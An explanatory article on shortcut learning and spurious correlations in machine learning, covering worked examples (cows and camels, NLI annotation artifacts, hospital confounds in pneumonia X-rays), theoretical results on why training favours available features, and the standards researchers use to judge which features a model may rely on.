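# Which Learned Biases a Model Should Use, How to Make It Ignore the Others, and How to Measure the Real Task

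## What is a learned bias, and why do models rely on the wrong ones?

A learned bias is a machine-learning model's tendency to let a property of its input affect its output because the two were correlated in its training data. For example, an image classifier might be more likely to answer "cow" when a photograph contains grass, and a language model might rate an answer higher because it is long. Many learned biases are useful, and a model without any would have learned nothing. A learned bias causes problems when the correlation behind it fails outside the training data, or when people object to it for other reasons.

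### Training, testing and the word "bias"

These models learn from examples, each of which pairs an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, with a label, the answer the model should give. In a language model's main training, the labels come from the text itself, because the task is to predict each next word fragment from the text before it. A feature is any property of the input that a model can detect, such as a word, a texture, or the length of a text.

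The model itself is a formula with adjustable numbers, its parameters. Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that make the average error on the training data as small as possible. For n inputs x_i with labels y_i, that means minimising

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i),

where f_θ(x_i) is the model's output and the loss ℓ is a penalty that grows as the output departs from the label. Textbooks call this empirical risk minimisation. Neural networks do it by gradient descent, which changes the parameters in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent computes each step from a small random batch of examples.

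A model could reach a low training error by memorising, so developers hold back some examples and score the model on those. This is a held-out test. A benchmark is a test set with a fixed scoring rule that many groups share so that they can compare their models. The training and test examples usually come from a single round of data collection, split at random. Such a test can detect memorising, but not a rule that works only on data from that collection. Exposing such a rule requires a distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it receives later, such as data from a new hospital or photos of cows on a beach.

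"Bias" has other meanings in the field. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method choose one rule over another when both fit the data, such as a preference for simple functions. Every method needs one, because data "cannot replace making assumptions" (*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, 2020). In everyday use, "bias" means prejudice against a group of people. A learned bias towards grass harms no such group, but a single model can involve all three kinds of bias. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) points out that most of the blond people in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits that researchers use to train hair-colour classifiers, are women. A classifier that treats signs of gender as evidence of blond hair has a learned bias, which the method's inductive bias helped to produce, and its mistakes will tend to fall on blond men.

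A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that someone judges the model should not rely on, though the link may be real. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) describes how researchers often call a correlation spurious when the model uses different features from the ones its developers consider relevant. A decision rule based on a spurious correlation is a shortcut, and the feature the model is meant to use is the core feature.

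### Cows and camels

A common example is a classifier that must tell cows from camels. Cows mostly stand on grass and camels on sand, so the classifier can use the ground to guess the animal. Real networks do pick up such clues. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* describes networks that fail to recognize a cow on a beach, and a network that might label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

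Suppose, using invented numbers, that half the photographs show cows and half show camels, and that in 95% of the training photographs the animal stands on its usual ground. A network can identify the animal correctly from its shape 90% of the time, and its mistakes don't depend on the ground. A thousand training photographs then divide as follows.

| | Shape read correctly | Shape misread |
|---|---|---|
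| Usual ground | 855 | 95 |
| Unusual ground | 45 | 5 |

The ground alone gives the right answer 95% of the time and the shape alone 90%. The statistically correct way to combine two independent clues is to add their log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that a clue is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. For the ground this is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, and for the shape ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20. If the photograph shows grass and the shape looks like a camel's, the ground outweighs the shape and the answer is "cow". In the table, the clues disagree in 140 photographs, and the ground is right in 95 of those. The best combined predictor therefore always gives the ground's answer, and the shape affects only how confident it is.

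The combined predictor scores 95% in training and 95% on a held-out test from the same collection. On photographs where ground and animal are unrelated, it scores 50%, no better than guessing. The shape rule scores 90% in both cases. The 95% average also hides the fact that the combined predictor gets every cow on sand wrong. Researchers therefore often report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of label and feature that the model handles worst. Here it is 0% for the combined predictor and 90% for the shape rule.

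Training worked as designed in this example, since it produced the rule with the lowest average error. A developer who chose between the two rules by held-out score would choose the one that fails on the beach. Researchers have since built the example into test problems. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) includes a synthetic version with three environments, which are labelled parts of the data whose correlations may differ. The background matches the animal in 95%, 97% and 99% of cases in the three environments. Waterbirds is a widely used image set with a similar correlation. In the version Lim and colleagues describe, 95% of waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of landbirds in front of land during training, but both figures fall to 50% in the test.

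### Why training favours the easy feature

By the arithmetic above, a model should stop relying on the ground as soon as the shape predicts the label better. If the usual ground appeared in only 85% of photographs, its log-odds would fall to 1.73 and the best predictor would follow the shape. Real networks do not switch so readily. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) explains this by separating a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input.

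To vary a feature's predictiveness and availability separately, the researchers generated artificial data from two hidden features, each of which indicated the correct class with a probability they chose. They made one feature more available by scaling it up in the input or by passing the other through layers of random nonlinear transformations. They then compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier for the same data, and counted any extra reliance on the more available feature as shortcut bias. When both features were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the more available one. When the researchers scaled the shortcut feature up 64-fold relative to the core feature, networks over-relied on it even though it was right only 85% of the time. Deeper networks showed more of this bias than shallow ones.

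In pictures, a larger object is more available to the model, just as a feature with a larger scale is. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours both hinted at the class, and ResNet-18, a standard image network, was biased towards the larger object even when its colour was the less reliable hint. A background is usually the largest thing in a photograph. As they made the background more predictive in Waterbirds, accuracy on birds against the "wrong" background fell much faster than it would have for the best possible classifier. Accuracy recovered when they enlarged the bird, cut patches out of the background or removed the background's colour. This recovery is the most convincing result because it comes from changing availability directly.

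Whether linear models share the fault is less clear. Hermann and colleagues proved, for an approximation of very wide networks, that a linear network has no availability bias, while a network of ReLU units (which pass positive values and block negative ones) is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a·μ, where a is the feature's scale and μ rises with its predictivity. The proof assumes that examples of one class scatter very little. Lim and colleagues dropped that assumption. In their linear model the training examples form clusters, and under simple conditions the direction of a cluster receives the weight

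w = πm / (s² + πm²),

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m the distance of its centre from the origin and s² the average scatter within clusters. With no scatter, π cancels and the weight is 1/m, so the majority has no special pull. With scatter, bigger clusters weigh more, and if most cows stand on grass the grassy direction wins. Photographs scatter widely. This does not refute the earlier theorem, which concerns the scale of a feature and not the size of its cluster, but it does mean that a linear model is no protection against shortcuts.

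The feature a network learns first can also hinder its learning of later ones. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved this for a small case. Their inputs are lists of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two numbers, so it is one class if they differ and the other if they match. Neither number alone carries any information about the label, so the network has to combine them. The third number agrees with the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples, and the remaining numbers are noise.

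When a ReLU network with one hidden layer is trained on this task by stochastic gradient descent, the weights for the shortcut and for the XOR both grow at first by a constant factor per step. The shortcut also gets a direct push that is larger by a factor of roughly √d, so its weights become much larger. Soon the network classifies the majority of examples by a wide margin. Those examples then contribute almost nothing to the gradient, and the XOR weights nearly stop growing. After about as much data as the network would have needed to learn XOR without the shortcut, its accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the third number agrees with the label and 0% on the rest.

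The theorem holds only if the exceptions become vanishingly rare as d grows. When λ was fixed and large enough in LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, the shortcut weights grew and then shrank, which allowed some neurons to learn the XOR later in training while others kept the shortcut. In an idealised version with a single neuron, the shortcut settles at a margin of ln((1−λ)/λ), which for λ = 0.05 is 2.94, the same value as for the ground in the cow example. The XOR weight then grows at a rate of 2λ(1−λ)·ln((1−λ)/λ), or about 0.28 at 5% exceptions and 0.09 at 1%, so learning the XOR takes longer when exceptions are rarer. Longer training helps here only because the XOR predicts the label perfectly, so the network must learn it to reach the lowest loss. It would not help in the same way if the network could read shapes only 90% of the time. The proof also covers only two-layer networks and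 yes-or-no data, which is much simpler than photographs.

Careful tuning may make a model rely more on spurious features. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, studied linear regression on inputs with a core part and a spurious part, where the label depends only on the core part. They replaced the core part with one from an unrelated example, kept the spurious part, and measured reliance as the covariance C between the model's output and the original label. For plain regression with enough data, the expected value of C is zero. But most practitioners add a ridge penalty, which keeps the coefficients small and often lowers the test error. Bombari and Mondelli proved, for Gaussian data and ample samples, that the penalty with the lowest error on data from the same source lies in a range where C is positive and increases with the penalty. They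 also showed that a certain kind of very large nonlinear model behaves like regression with a ridge penalty even when none is added.

Their example is a boat against a blue background. The blue helps a model predict boats as long as the boats in the test also tend to appear on blue, even though blue doesn't make anything a boat. Once the core and spurious parts are independent, relying on the spurious part hurts accuracy. With outputs and labels scaled to unit size, the squared error is at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²), a bound that rises with the model's reliance C on the spurious part.

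### A test that models could pass without the question

If the test shares the training data's regularities, a high score may reflect the shortcut. The same regularities can then distort both what the model learns and what the test measures. The best-known demonstration, from 2018, involved natural language inference. In this task, a model receives a premise and a hypothesis and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (the "neutral" label). Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for SNLI, a large dataset for the task. They saw a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind.

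In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, using single words and pairs of adjacent words. Nobody can say whether a hypothesis follows from an unknown premise, yet the classifier scored 67.0% on SNLI, where always guessing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied text, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, compared with about 35% for always guessing the most common label.

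The clues came from the habits of people writing quickly. To contradict a caption, workers often added a negation, so "nobody", "no" and "never" marked contradictions. To write something that had to be true, they made the caption vaguer, changing "dog" to "animal" or "beach" to "outdoors". For neutral sentences they invented a purpose or a reason, which made those sentences longer. Some of these habits may have come from the instructions, which included an example that changed two dogs running through a field to animals outdoors. Evidence from other datasets also points to the writing process. *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2020) cites a study by Poliak and others that found the largest effects in datasets where people had been asked to write the hypotheses.

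Gururangan and colleagues then tested how much the leading models depended on such clues. They split the SNLI test set into an "easy" part, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and a "hard" part, which it got wrong. The strongest of their three models scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. A score of 72.7% is still far above guessing, so the model had learned something about how premises relate to hypotheses. The gap between the two parts is an imperfect measure of how much the model relied on the clues, because some easy items test real inference (a dog is an animal) and hard items may be hard for more than one reason. Even so, the overall score overstated the model's ability to do natural language inference, which the benchmark is meant to measure. Psychologists call this a failure of construct validity.

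Deleting the easy examples would not have repaired the dataset. As Gururangan and colleagues noted, if every contradiction containing "no" is removed, the word becomes a sign that a sentence is *not* a contradiction, and the next model can learn that instead. The problem was how often certain words appeared with each label, even though no single example was wrong. Hypotheses written by language models also contain such clues. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), two classifiers trained only on SNLI's human-written hypotheses scored 64% and 72% on SNLI, and 82% and 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4.

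## Can the training data show which features a model should use?

Training data can show that a feature is useless, but it cannot by itself show which of the useful features a model should rely on. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* notes that infinitely many functions fit any finite training set. Functions that fit the set perfectly give the same answers on every example in it, so they can differ only on inputs outside the set, for which it has no labels. A reason to prefer one function must therefore come from outside the data, for example from the learning method's inductive bias or from someone who knows more about the task. A held-out test set from the same collection usually also lacks the inputs on which these functions differ.

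Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, and a network can recognise both the shape and the ground without error. The photographs never show a cow on sand or a camel on grass. A rule can give either answer for each of these two combinations, so four rules fit the data: follow the shape, follow the ground, answer "cow" only if both clues suggest a cow, or answer "cow" if either does. A third clue with the same perfect correlation, such as the colour of the sky, would raise the number of rules to 64. More photographs from the same source would not rule out any of them.

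*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) calls this a complete spurious correlation and describes the correct rule as "fundamentally underspecified". When the correlation is incomplete, the data can favour one rule over another, as they favoured the ground in the earlier example.

The same photographs and labels could serve different purposes. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, uses the Waterbirds task as an example. The background is spurious if the classifier is meant to judge by the bird, but the bird is spurious if the classifier is meant to judge by the habitat. The strength of a correlation does not show which feature is spurious, and the survey points out that even a perfect correlation can be spurious.

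### Equal scores, different models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, examined how much this matters in practice. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models with about the same held-out performance. They distinguish this from a structural conflict, in which the best predictor for the training data has to use an unwanted feature. For example, a skin-lesion classifier relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks may have reflected information that the rest of the image lacked. If so, any model with the lowest possible error would use them, and every training run should have the same fault. Runs of an underspecified pipeline, by contrast, can have different faults even when their scores are equal.

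A standard model of epidemics has the same problem with only two parameters. Infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and stay infectious for D days on average. Early in an outbreak, almost everyone is still susceptible and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. A disease with β = 1.3 and D = 1 grows at a rate of 0.3 per day, and so does one with β = 0.35 and D = 20. In the model, about 3% of the population would be infectious at the peak of the first outbreak, compared with about 58% for the second. In D'Amour and colleagues' simulations, the forecast depended on the value of D from which gradient descent started. Epidemiologists can narrow the range with data on how the virus behaves in patients, which case counts do not include.

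For neural networks, the researchers ran the same pipeline many times, in most cases changing only the random seed, which determines arbitrary details such as the starting weights. They confirmed that the resulting models had nearly equal held-out scores, then gave them stress tests, which use inputs designed to expose a particular weakness.

Fifty copies of ResNet-50 averaged 75.9% on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The ImageNet scores were a poor guide to which copies would score higher on the pixelated versions. Thirty copies of a larger network, trained on far more data, averaged 86.2% on ImageNet, but their scores on images with altered contrast still varied, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

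The seed explains the spread of the scores on pixelated images but not the fall from 75.9% to about 20%, which all fifty copies shared. That fall may come from an inductive bias the copies share. Changing the seed reaches only a small part of the set of equally good models, so D'Amour and colleagues think their results underestimate underspecification.

Their language experiments bear more directly on which features a model uses. They trained the language model BERT from scratch five times, then fine-tuned each copy (trained it further on a specific task) twenty times. One task was to work out which person a pronoun refers to, and all hundred models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The researchers then tried sentences where the wording determines the answer but a gender stereotype might interfere. They measured the correlation between each model's gender associations for professions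 and the actual share of women in those professions. It ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and was almost unrelated to the model's accuracy on the main task (the rank correlation was 0.08). A strong gender association was therefore unnecessary for the task, and the seed affected how strong it became.

The same was true of natural language inference. Scores on one of the MultiNLI test sets ranged only from 83.4% to 84.4% and barely predicted scores on HANS, a test set in which words shared by the premise and hypothesis no longer indicate entailment.

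The medical results are mixed. Ten retina classifiers varied more on images from a type of camera they had not seen in training than on the ordinary test, and the smaller number of images does not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). Ten skin classifiers also varied across skin types, but sampling noise could explain the variation for three of the four types tested, and the evidence for the fourth was weak (p = 0.03). Models that predicted kidney injury from hospital records relied to different degrees on the time of day and on which laboratory tests staff had ordered. In a preliminary experiment, a model did just as well on the ordinary test after the time stamps were removed from its input, so models could use the time of day but did not need it to fit the training data.

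Daniels and colleagues built on this work with ACE, a method that finds several candidate rules before anyone chooses between them. ACE trains a group of classifiers to agree on the labelled examples and to disagree confidently on some unlabelled examples from the new setting. With unlabelled photographs of cows on sand, one classifier could learn the shape and another the ground, and a few labelled photographs from the new setting would then identify the right one. The method needs an assumption about how often the rules disagree in the new setting. In tests on six datasets with complete correlations, a version that assumed at least 50% disagreement did poorly when the true rate was lower. Choosing between the rules still depends on labels that the original training set did not contain.

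### Why pooled data cannot reveal the stable feature

Another approach is to look for features whose relation to the label is stable. If the data come from several hospitals, that relation might stay the same across hospitals for core features and vary for spurious ones. This requires knowing which hospital each example came from. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that no method can identify the stable features from the pooled data without that or some other extra information.

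Their counterexample uses two yes-or-no features, which they later turned into the shape and colour of handwritten digits. The data come in equal parts from two environments. In one process, the shape causes the label, which causes the colour. In the other, the colour causes the label, which causes the shape. The table gives the share of examples in which each feature matches the label.

| | Shape, environment 1 | Shape, environment 2 | Colour, environment 1 | Colour, environment 2 |
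|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape causes the label | 75% | 75% | 80% | 90% |
| Colour causes the label | 80% | 70% | 85% | 85% |

The stable feature is easy to see when the environments are labelled. Without the labels, both processes produce the same distribution. Shape is right 75% of the time and colour 85%. Both features are right 63.75% of the time, only shape 11.25%, only colour 21.25%, and neither 3.75%. A learning method has no basis for treating the two processes differently, so whatever it learns will be wrong for at least one of them.

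Lin and colleagues confirmed this with images. In their test sets, the unstable feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Uses environment labels | Test accuracy when shape is stable | Test accuracy when colour is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from failure (LfF) | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Environment inference (EIIL) | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
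| Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL infers the environments using an ordinarily trained model, which it assumes relies on the spurious feature. Colour is the better predictor in both training sets, so the ordinary model relies on it and EIIL discards it. Discarding colour is correct for one training set but badly wrong for the other. IRM, which looks for features with the same relation to the label in every environment, succeeded on both.

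The general proof relies on the chain rule of probability, which lets one break up a joint distribution in any order. For an invariant feature X_v, a spurious feature X_s and a label Y,

P(X_v, X_s, Y) = P(X_s) · P(Y | X_s) · P(X_v | Y, X_s).

The right-hand side describes a process that first draws X_s, then generates the label from it, and then generates X_v from both. We can write each step as a function of the earlier variables and random noise. This gives a second process in which X_s causes the label directly, and its data have exactly the same distribution as the original's. If there are several invariant features, swapping one of them is enough. Someone could reasonably reject the second process because it may look contrived, but that adds an assumption about which processes are likely.

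Lin and colleagues also showed what extra information would be enough. Suppose each example comes with a side variable Z, such as the date or place of a photograph, and let ρ(Z) be any way of grouping the examples by Z. Write H(Y | X) for the uncertainty about the label that remains once X is known. Their method, ZIN, needs two conditions:

- H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v) for every grouping, so that Z adds nothing about the label once the invariant features are known.
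- H(Y | X_s) − H(Y | X_s, ρ(Z)) > 0 for each spurious feature under at least one grouping, so that its relation to the label visibly changes.

With some further technical assumptions, these conditions are sufficient for the method to find the invariant features, and they are also necessary. They exclude groupings based on the labels, because such groupings add information about the label. A method therefore cannot safely create its own environments from the training examples.

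Nobody can check the first condition directly without already knowing the invariant features, so the choice of Z depends on background knowledge. In one experiment, models were trained to classify land cover from satellite data from outside Africa, then tested on data from Africa. Ordinary training scored 58.3%, ZIN with climate data 62.5% and ZIN with location 66.1%. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower score with climate data than with location to the fact that climate itself carries information about land cover, which violates the first condition.

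The guarantee also fails if the core feature predicts the label perfectly. A model that uses this feature then has zero error in every environment, so adding a spurious feature creates no detectable instability. Lin and colleagues expect this to be rare because most labels contain some noise, but it happens in the cows and camels example, where a network can recognise the animals' shapes without error.

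### Does causation settle the matter?

A correlation can be worth using even if it is spurious in the statisticians' sense, which means that it is not causal. On a common view, one thing causes another if intervening to change the first also changes the second. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* gives the example of tides and moonlight. The moon's phase affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night, so the tide predicts the moonlight. Holding back the tide with a barrier would not dim the moon, so the correlation is not causal. But it is stable, and a model could use either quantity to estimate the other.

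Symptoms are another problem for this reply. Doctors rightly use a fever as evidence of an infection, even though the fever does not cause the infection. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes the general case as a chain in which A causes B and B causes C. Predicting B from C usually works, but an intervention, such as a drug that lowers fever, can make it unreliable.

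When crowd workers wrote "nobody" to make a sentence contradict a caption, the label led to the word, just as an infection leads to a fever. Researchers call the word a shortcut, even though doctors treat the fever as a symptom, because the two have different purposes. A doctor wants to detect the infection by any reliable sign, but the benchmark is meant to test whether a model can relate two sentences.

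The reply also fails because people may object to a model using a feature even when it is causal. If an employer preferred men, for example, an applicant's sex did affect who got the job. Even with a correct causal definition, the training data would not show which features a model should use. Models usually learn from a fixed sample without interventions, and Lin and colleagues' two processes produce the same sample from opposite causes.

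A causal model is still useful once someone has assumed it, because it shows which interventions would break which predictions. The probability of the label given its direct causes stays the same under any intervention that does not act on the label itself, while its probability given other features may change. For example, a tidal barrier would spoil an estimate of moonlight from the tide, but not one from the moon's phase. The causal model does not show whether anyone will build the barrier, and relying only on direct causes reduces accuracy if nobody does. In the image set where shape causes the label, a classifier that saw only the shape scored 75.2% on the training data, compared with 86.4% for one trained in the ordinary way.

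### Defining spuriousness by where the model will work

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, define spuriousness relative to a particular deployment. They split a model's input into a core part c and another part s. The second part is spurious if it adds information about the label y in training but not in deployment:

P_train(y | c, s) ≠ P_train(y | c), and P_deploy(y | c, s) = P_deploy(y | c).

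A model whose only input is the tide can acceptably use it to predict moonlight on the same coast, but the tide is a spurious feature behind a barrier.

Tanaka and colleagues apply the idea to programs that search for the lowest value of a mathematical function. Some of these programs use only the order of the values, so stretching the values without changing their order doesn't affect the search. The researchers trained a model to predict how often one such program would beat another, based on numerical descriptions of the function. On ordinary test functions, its R², the share of variation it explained, was 0.85. Stretching the values left the correct answers unchanged, but R² fell to 0.23. A model that used only descriptions unaffected by stretching had an R² of 0.45 on both the original and the stretched functions. The researchers could design this test because they knew how the search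 programs work.

The definition misses some cases. If shape identifies the animal perfectly in training, the ground adds no information, so it does not count as spurious, even though a network could rely on it entirely. A correlation that reverses in deployment, like the colour correlation in one of Lin and colleagues' test sets, does not count either, because it is still informative.

Someone also has to specify the deployment distribution. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* points out that researchers rarely do so, and that no function can generalise to every possible distribution. If a correlation had to hold in all of them to avoid being spurious, every correlation would be spurious. Under Tanaka and colleagues' definition, a correlation that still predicts the outcome in deployment is not spurious, even if that is because the employer still prefers men.

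## By what standards do people call a feature acceptable?

Researchers mostly use four standards to decide whether a model may rely on a feature: whether the feature is relevant to the task, whether its link to the label will hold on new data, whether a person would use it, and whether using it causes harm. Bell and Wang identified these standards in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a survey of how published papers justify calling a correlation spurious.

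Bell and Wang screened a random sample of papers and kept 49, then added 16 frequently cited works from the bibliographies. They each coded the 65 papers independently, then compared their interpretations and agreed on four categories. They and a research assistant screened another 513 papers and applied the categories to the 222 that qualified. They looked for justifications that did not fit, but the categories covered the larger set too.

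| Standard | Papers using it (of 287) | What someone must specify first |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisability | 126 (44%) | The data the model will meet |
| Relevance | 104 (36%) | The task |
| Harmfulness | 80 (28%) | What counts as harm |
| Human-likeness | 53 (18%) | Which people, and how they do the task |

Some papers used several standards, and only 12 (4%) relied on a causal definition. Many papers never state their standard, so the counts depend on Bell and Wang's interpretation. The counts are also based on what researchers publish, which may differ from how researchers make decisions at work.

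### What each standard requires

Under the relevance standard, a model should use only features that bear on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* formalizes this by treating some input features as relevant to a given task and defining any correlation between the others and the target as spurious. The definition takes the relevant features as given, so someone still has to decide which features those are.

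In image classification, researchers usually assume that the object is relevant and the background is not. Bell and Wang question this with a photograph from ImageNet's "tench" class, which shows an angler posing with a fish. Each ImageNet picture gets one of a thousand labels, which include "scuba diver" and "sturgeon" but not "angler" or "person", so only the fish's pixels are relevant. The photographer would probably have said that the picture shows a person proud of a catch, and for that description the person matters at least as much as the fish. The available labels, rather than the photograph itself, determined what was relevant.

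Under the generalisability standard, a correlation is acceptable if it holds beyond the training data, so someone has to say which other data matter. Researchers often ask for robustness to "natural" shifts or "real-world" conditions, but these phrases leave most of that choice unspecified. Bell and Wang note that a natural shift could mean photographs from another city or from another continent, and a correlation might hold under one shift but not the other.

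Human-likeness is hard to specify. Psychologists have drawn most of their participants from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and some findings about visual perception differ substantially elsewhere. Researchers also disagree about whether a model should just give the same answers as people or reach them in the same way, which requires knowing how people do it. The standard also conflicts with the common aim of outperforming people. For example, a developer who wants a system to diagnose disease better than doctors has a reason to let it use signs that doctors miss.

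The harmfulness standard rules out correlations that hurt people, but researchers disagree about what counts as harm. Online comments that mention minority groups are more often abusive, because those groups receive so much abuse. A toxicity filter that learns this correlation may wrongly flag harmless comments containing words such as "gay" or "lesbian", silencing the people it should protect. The correlation is real and stable, so a developer who cared only about average accuracy might keep it.

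In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, 95% of the people with blond hair are women. Researchers call the link between gender and hair colour spurious because gender is a protected attribute, although Bell and Wang doubt that a hair-colour classifier demeans anyone much by using it. A rule against any use of protected attributes would forbid using this correlation. A rule against demeaning associations might allow it, and a rule against unequal error rates would require checking how often the classifier is wrong about blond men.

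### The hospital in the X-ray

A medical example shows how much these specifications matter. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. In total, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images were labeled as showing pneumonia. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random image with pneumonia higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

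A neural network trained on images from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined set, so much of the combined score came from telling the hospitals apart. On images from a third hospital network, in Indiana, the neural network's AUC was 0.815.

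To test the explanation, Zech and colleagues assembled sets of 20,000 patients, with half from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

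The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the network did at the original hospitals, but this gain did not carry over to Indiana. The Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the figures in the last column are imprecise, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two columns in the lower rows (P < 0.001).

In this study, the researchers also trained a separate network to identify which hospital an image came from. It was right for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH, and heat maps showed that it was strongly influenced by a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. Accounts of the study often mention this token, but the study did not establish that the pneumonia network used it. Covering the token would not have hidden the hospital, because other parts of the image also identified it. In a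 sample of 100 NIH images, an average of about 36 of the 49 regions in each image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

For a system that should diagnose pneumonia at any hospital, the token fails all four standards. It is not evidence about the lungs, its link to pneumonia can fail at a new hospital, a radiologist would not read it as a symptom, and a patient whose pneumonia the system missed could go untreated. For a system that would serve only Mount Sinai and the NIH, the token would meet the generalisability standard as long as the pneumonia rates stayed the same.

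Within Mount Sinai, the department is a harder case. Portable X-rays from the inpatient wards showed pneumonia more often than those from the emergency department (41.1% against 32.8%), and a network could perfectly tell which of the two an X-ray came from. The department is irrelevant to reporting what the lungs look like, but it is relevant to estimating how likely the patient is to have pneumonia. Doctors also use a patient's history and other symptoms for that diagnosis.

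Zech and colleagues also discuss chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. Since hospitals everywhere use these tubes, the network might score well on X-rays from new hospitals, yet miss untreated patients in an emergency department. A developer can call this a failure to generalise, but only after naming untreated patients as the relevant population. Testing at more hospitals would not have revealed the problem if most of their patients with collapsed lungs already had tubes.

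### Features that people cannot see

The standards differ most clearly on features that predict well but people cannot perceive. Researchers discovered such features through adversarial examples, which are inputs changed very slightly to make a model answer wrongly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that many of these changes work because they alter patterns that help classify ordinary images.

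Their definitions treat a feature f as a function that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

so that on average its sign agrees with the label. It is robust if it remains useful after an adversary makes the worst allowed change δ to each input:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

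A useful, non-robust feature is correlated with the label, but small changes to the input can cancel or reverse that correlation. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish these features from useful, robust ones, since both reduce the average error.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether a network can learn to classify from non-robust features alone. They took a picture, say of a dog, changed it imperceptibly until a standard network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They built training sets from such pictures, so nearly every label looked wrong. They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

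| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new label fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, so guessing would score about 10%. The last row is the strongest evidence. If every dog is relabeled "cat", a network can do well in training by learning to call anything with a dog's visible features a cat, but this rule would fail on the ordinary test. The network could therefore reach 43.7% only by learning something from the invisible changes. The version with random labels is weaker evidence because a little information from the visible features can leak into the new labels.

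Later work limits the result but doesn't overturn it. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of model weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for causes other than non-robust features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features look like noise but are tied to meaningful patterns, while others are artefacts of the dataset.

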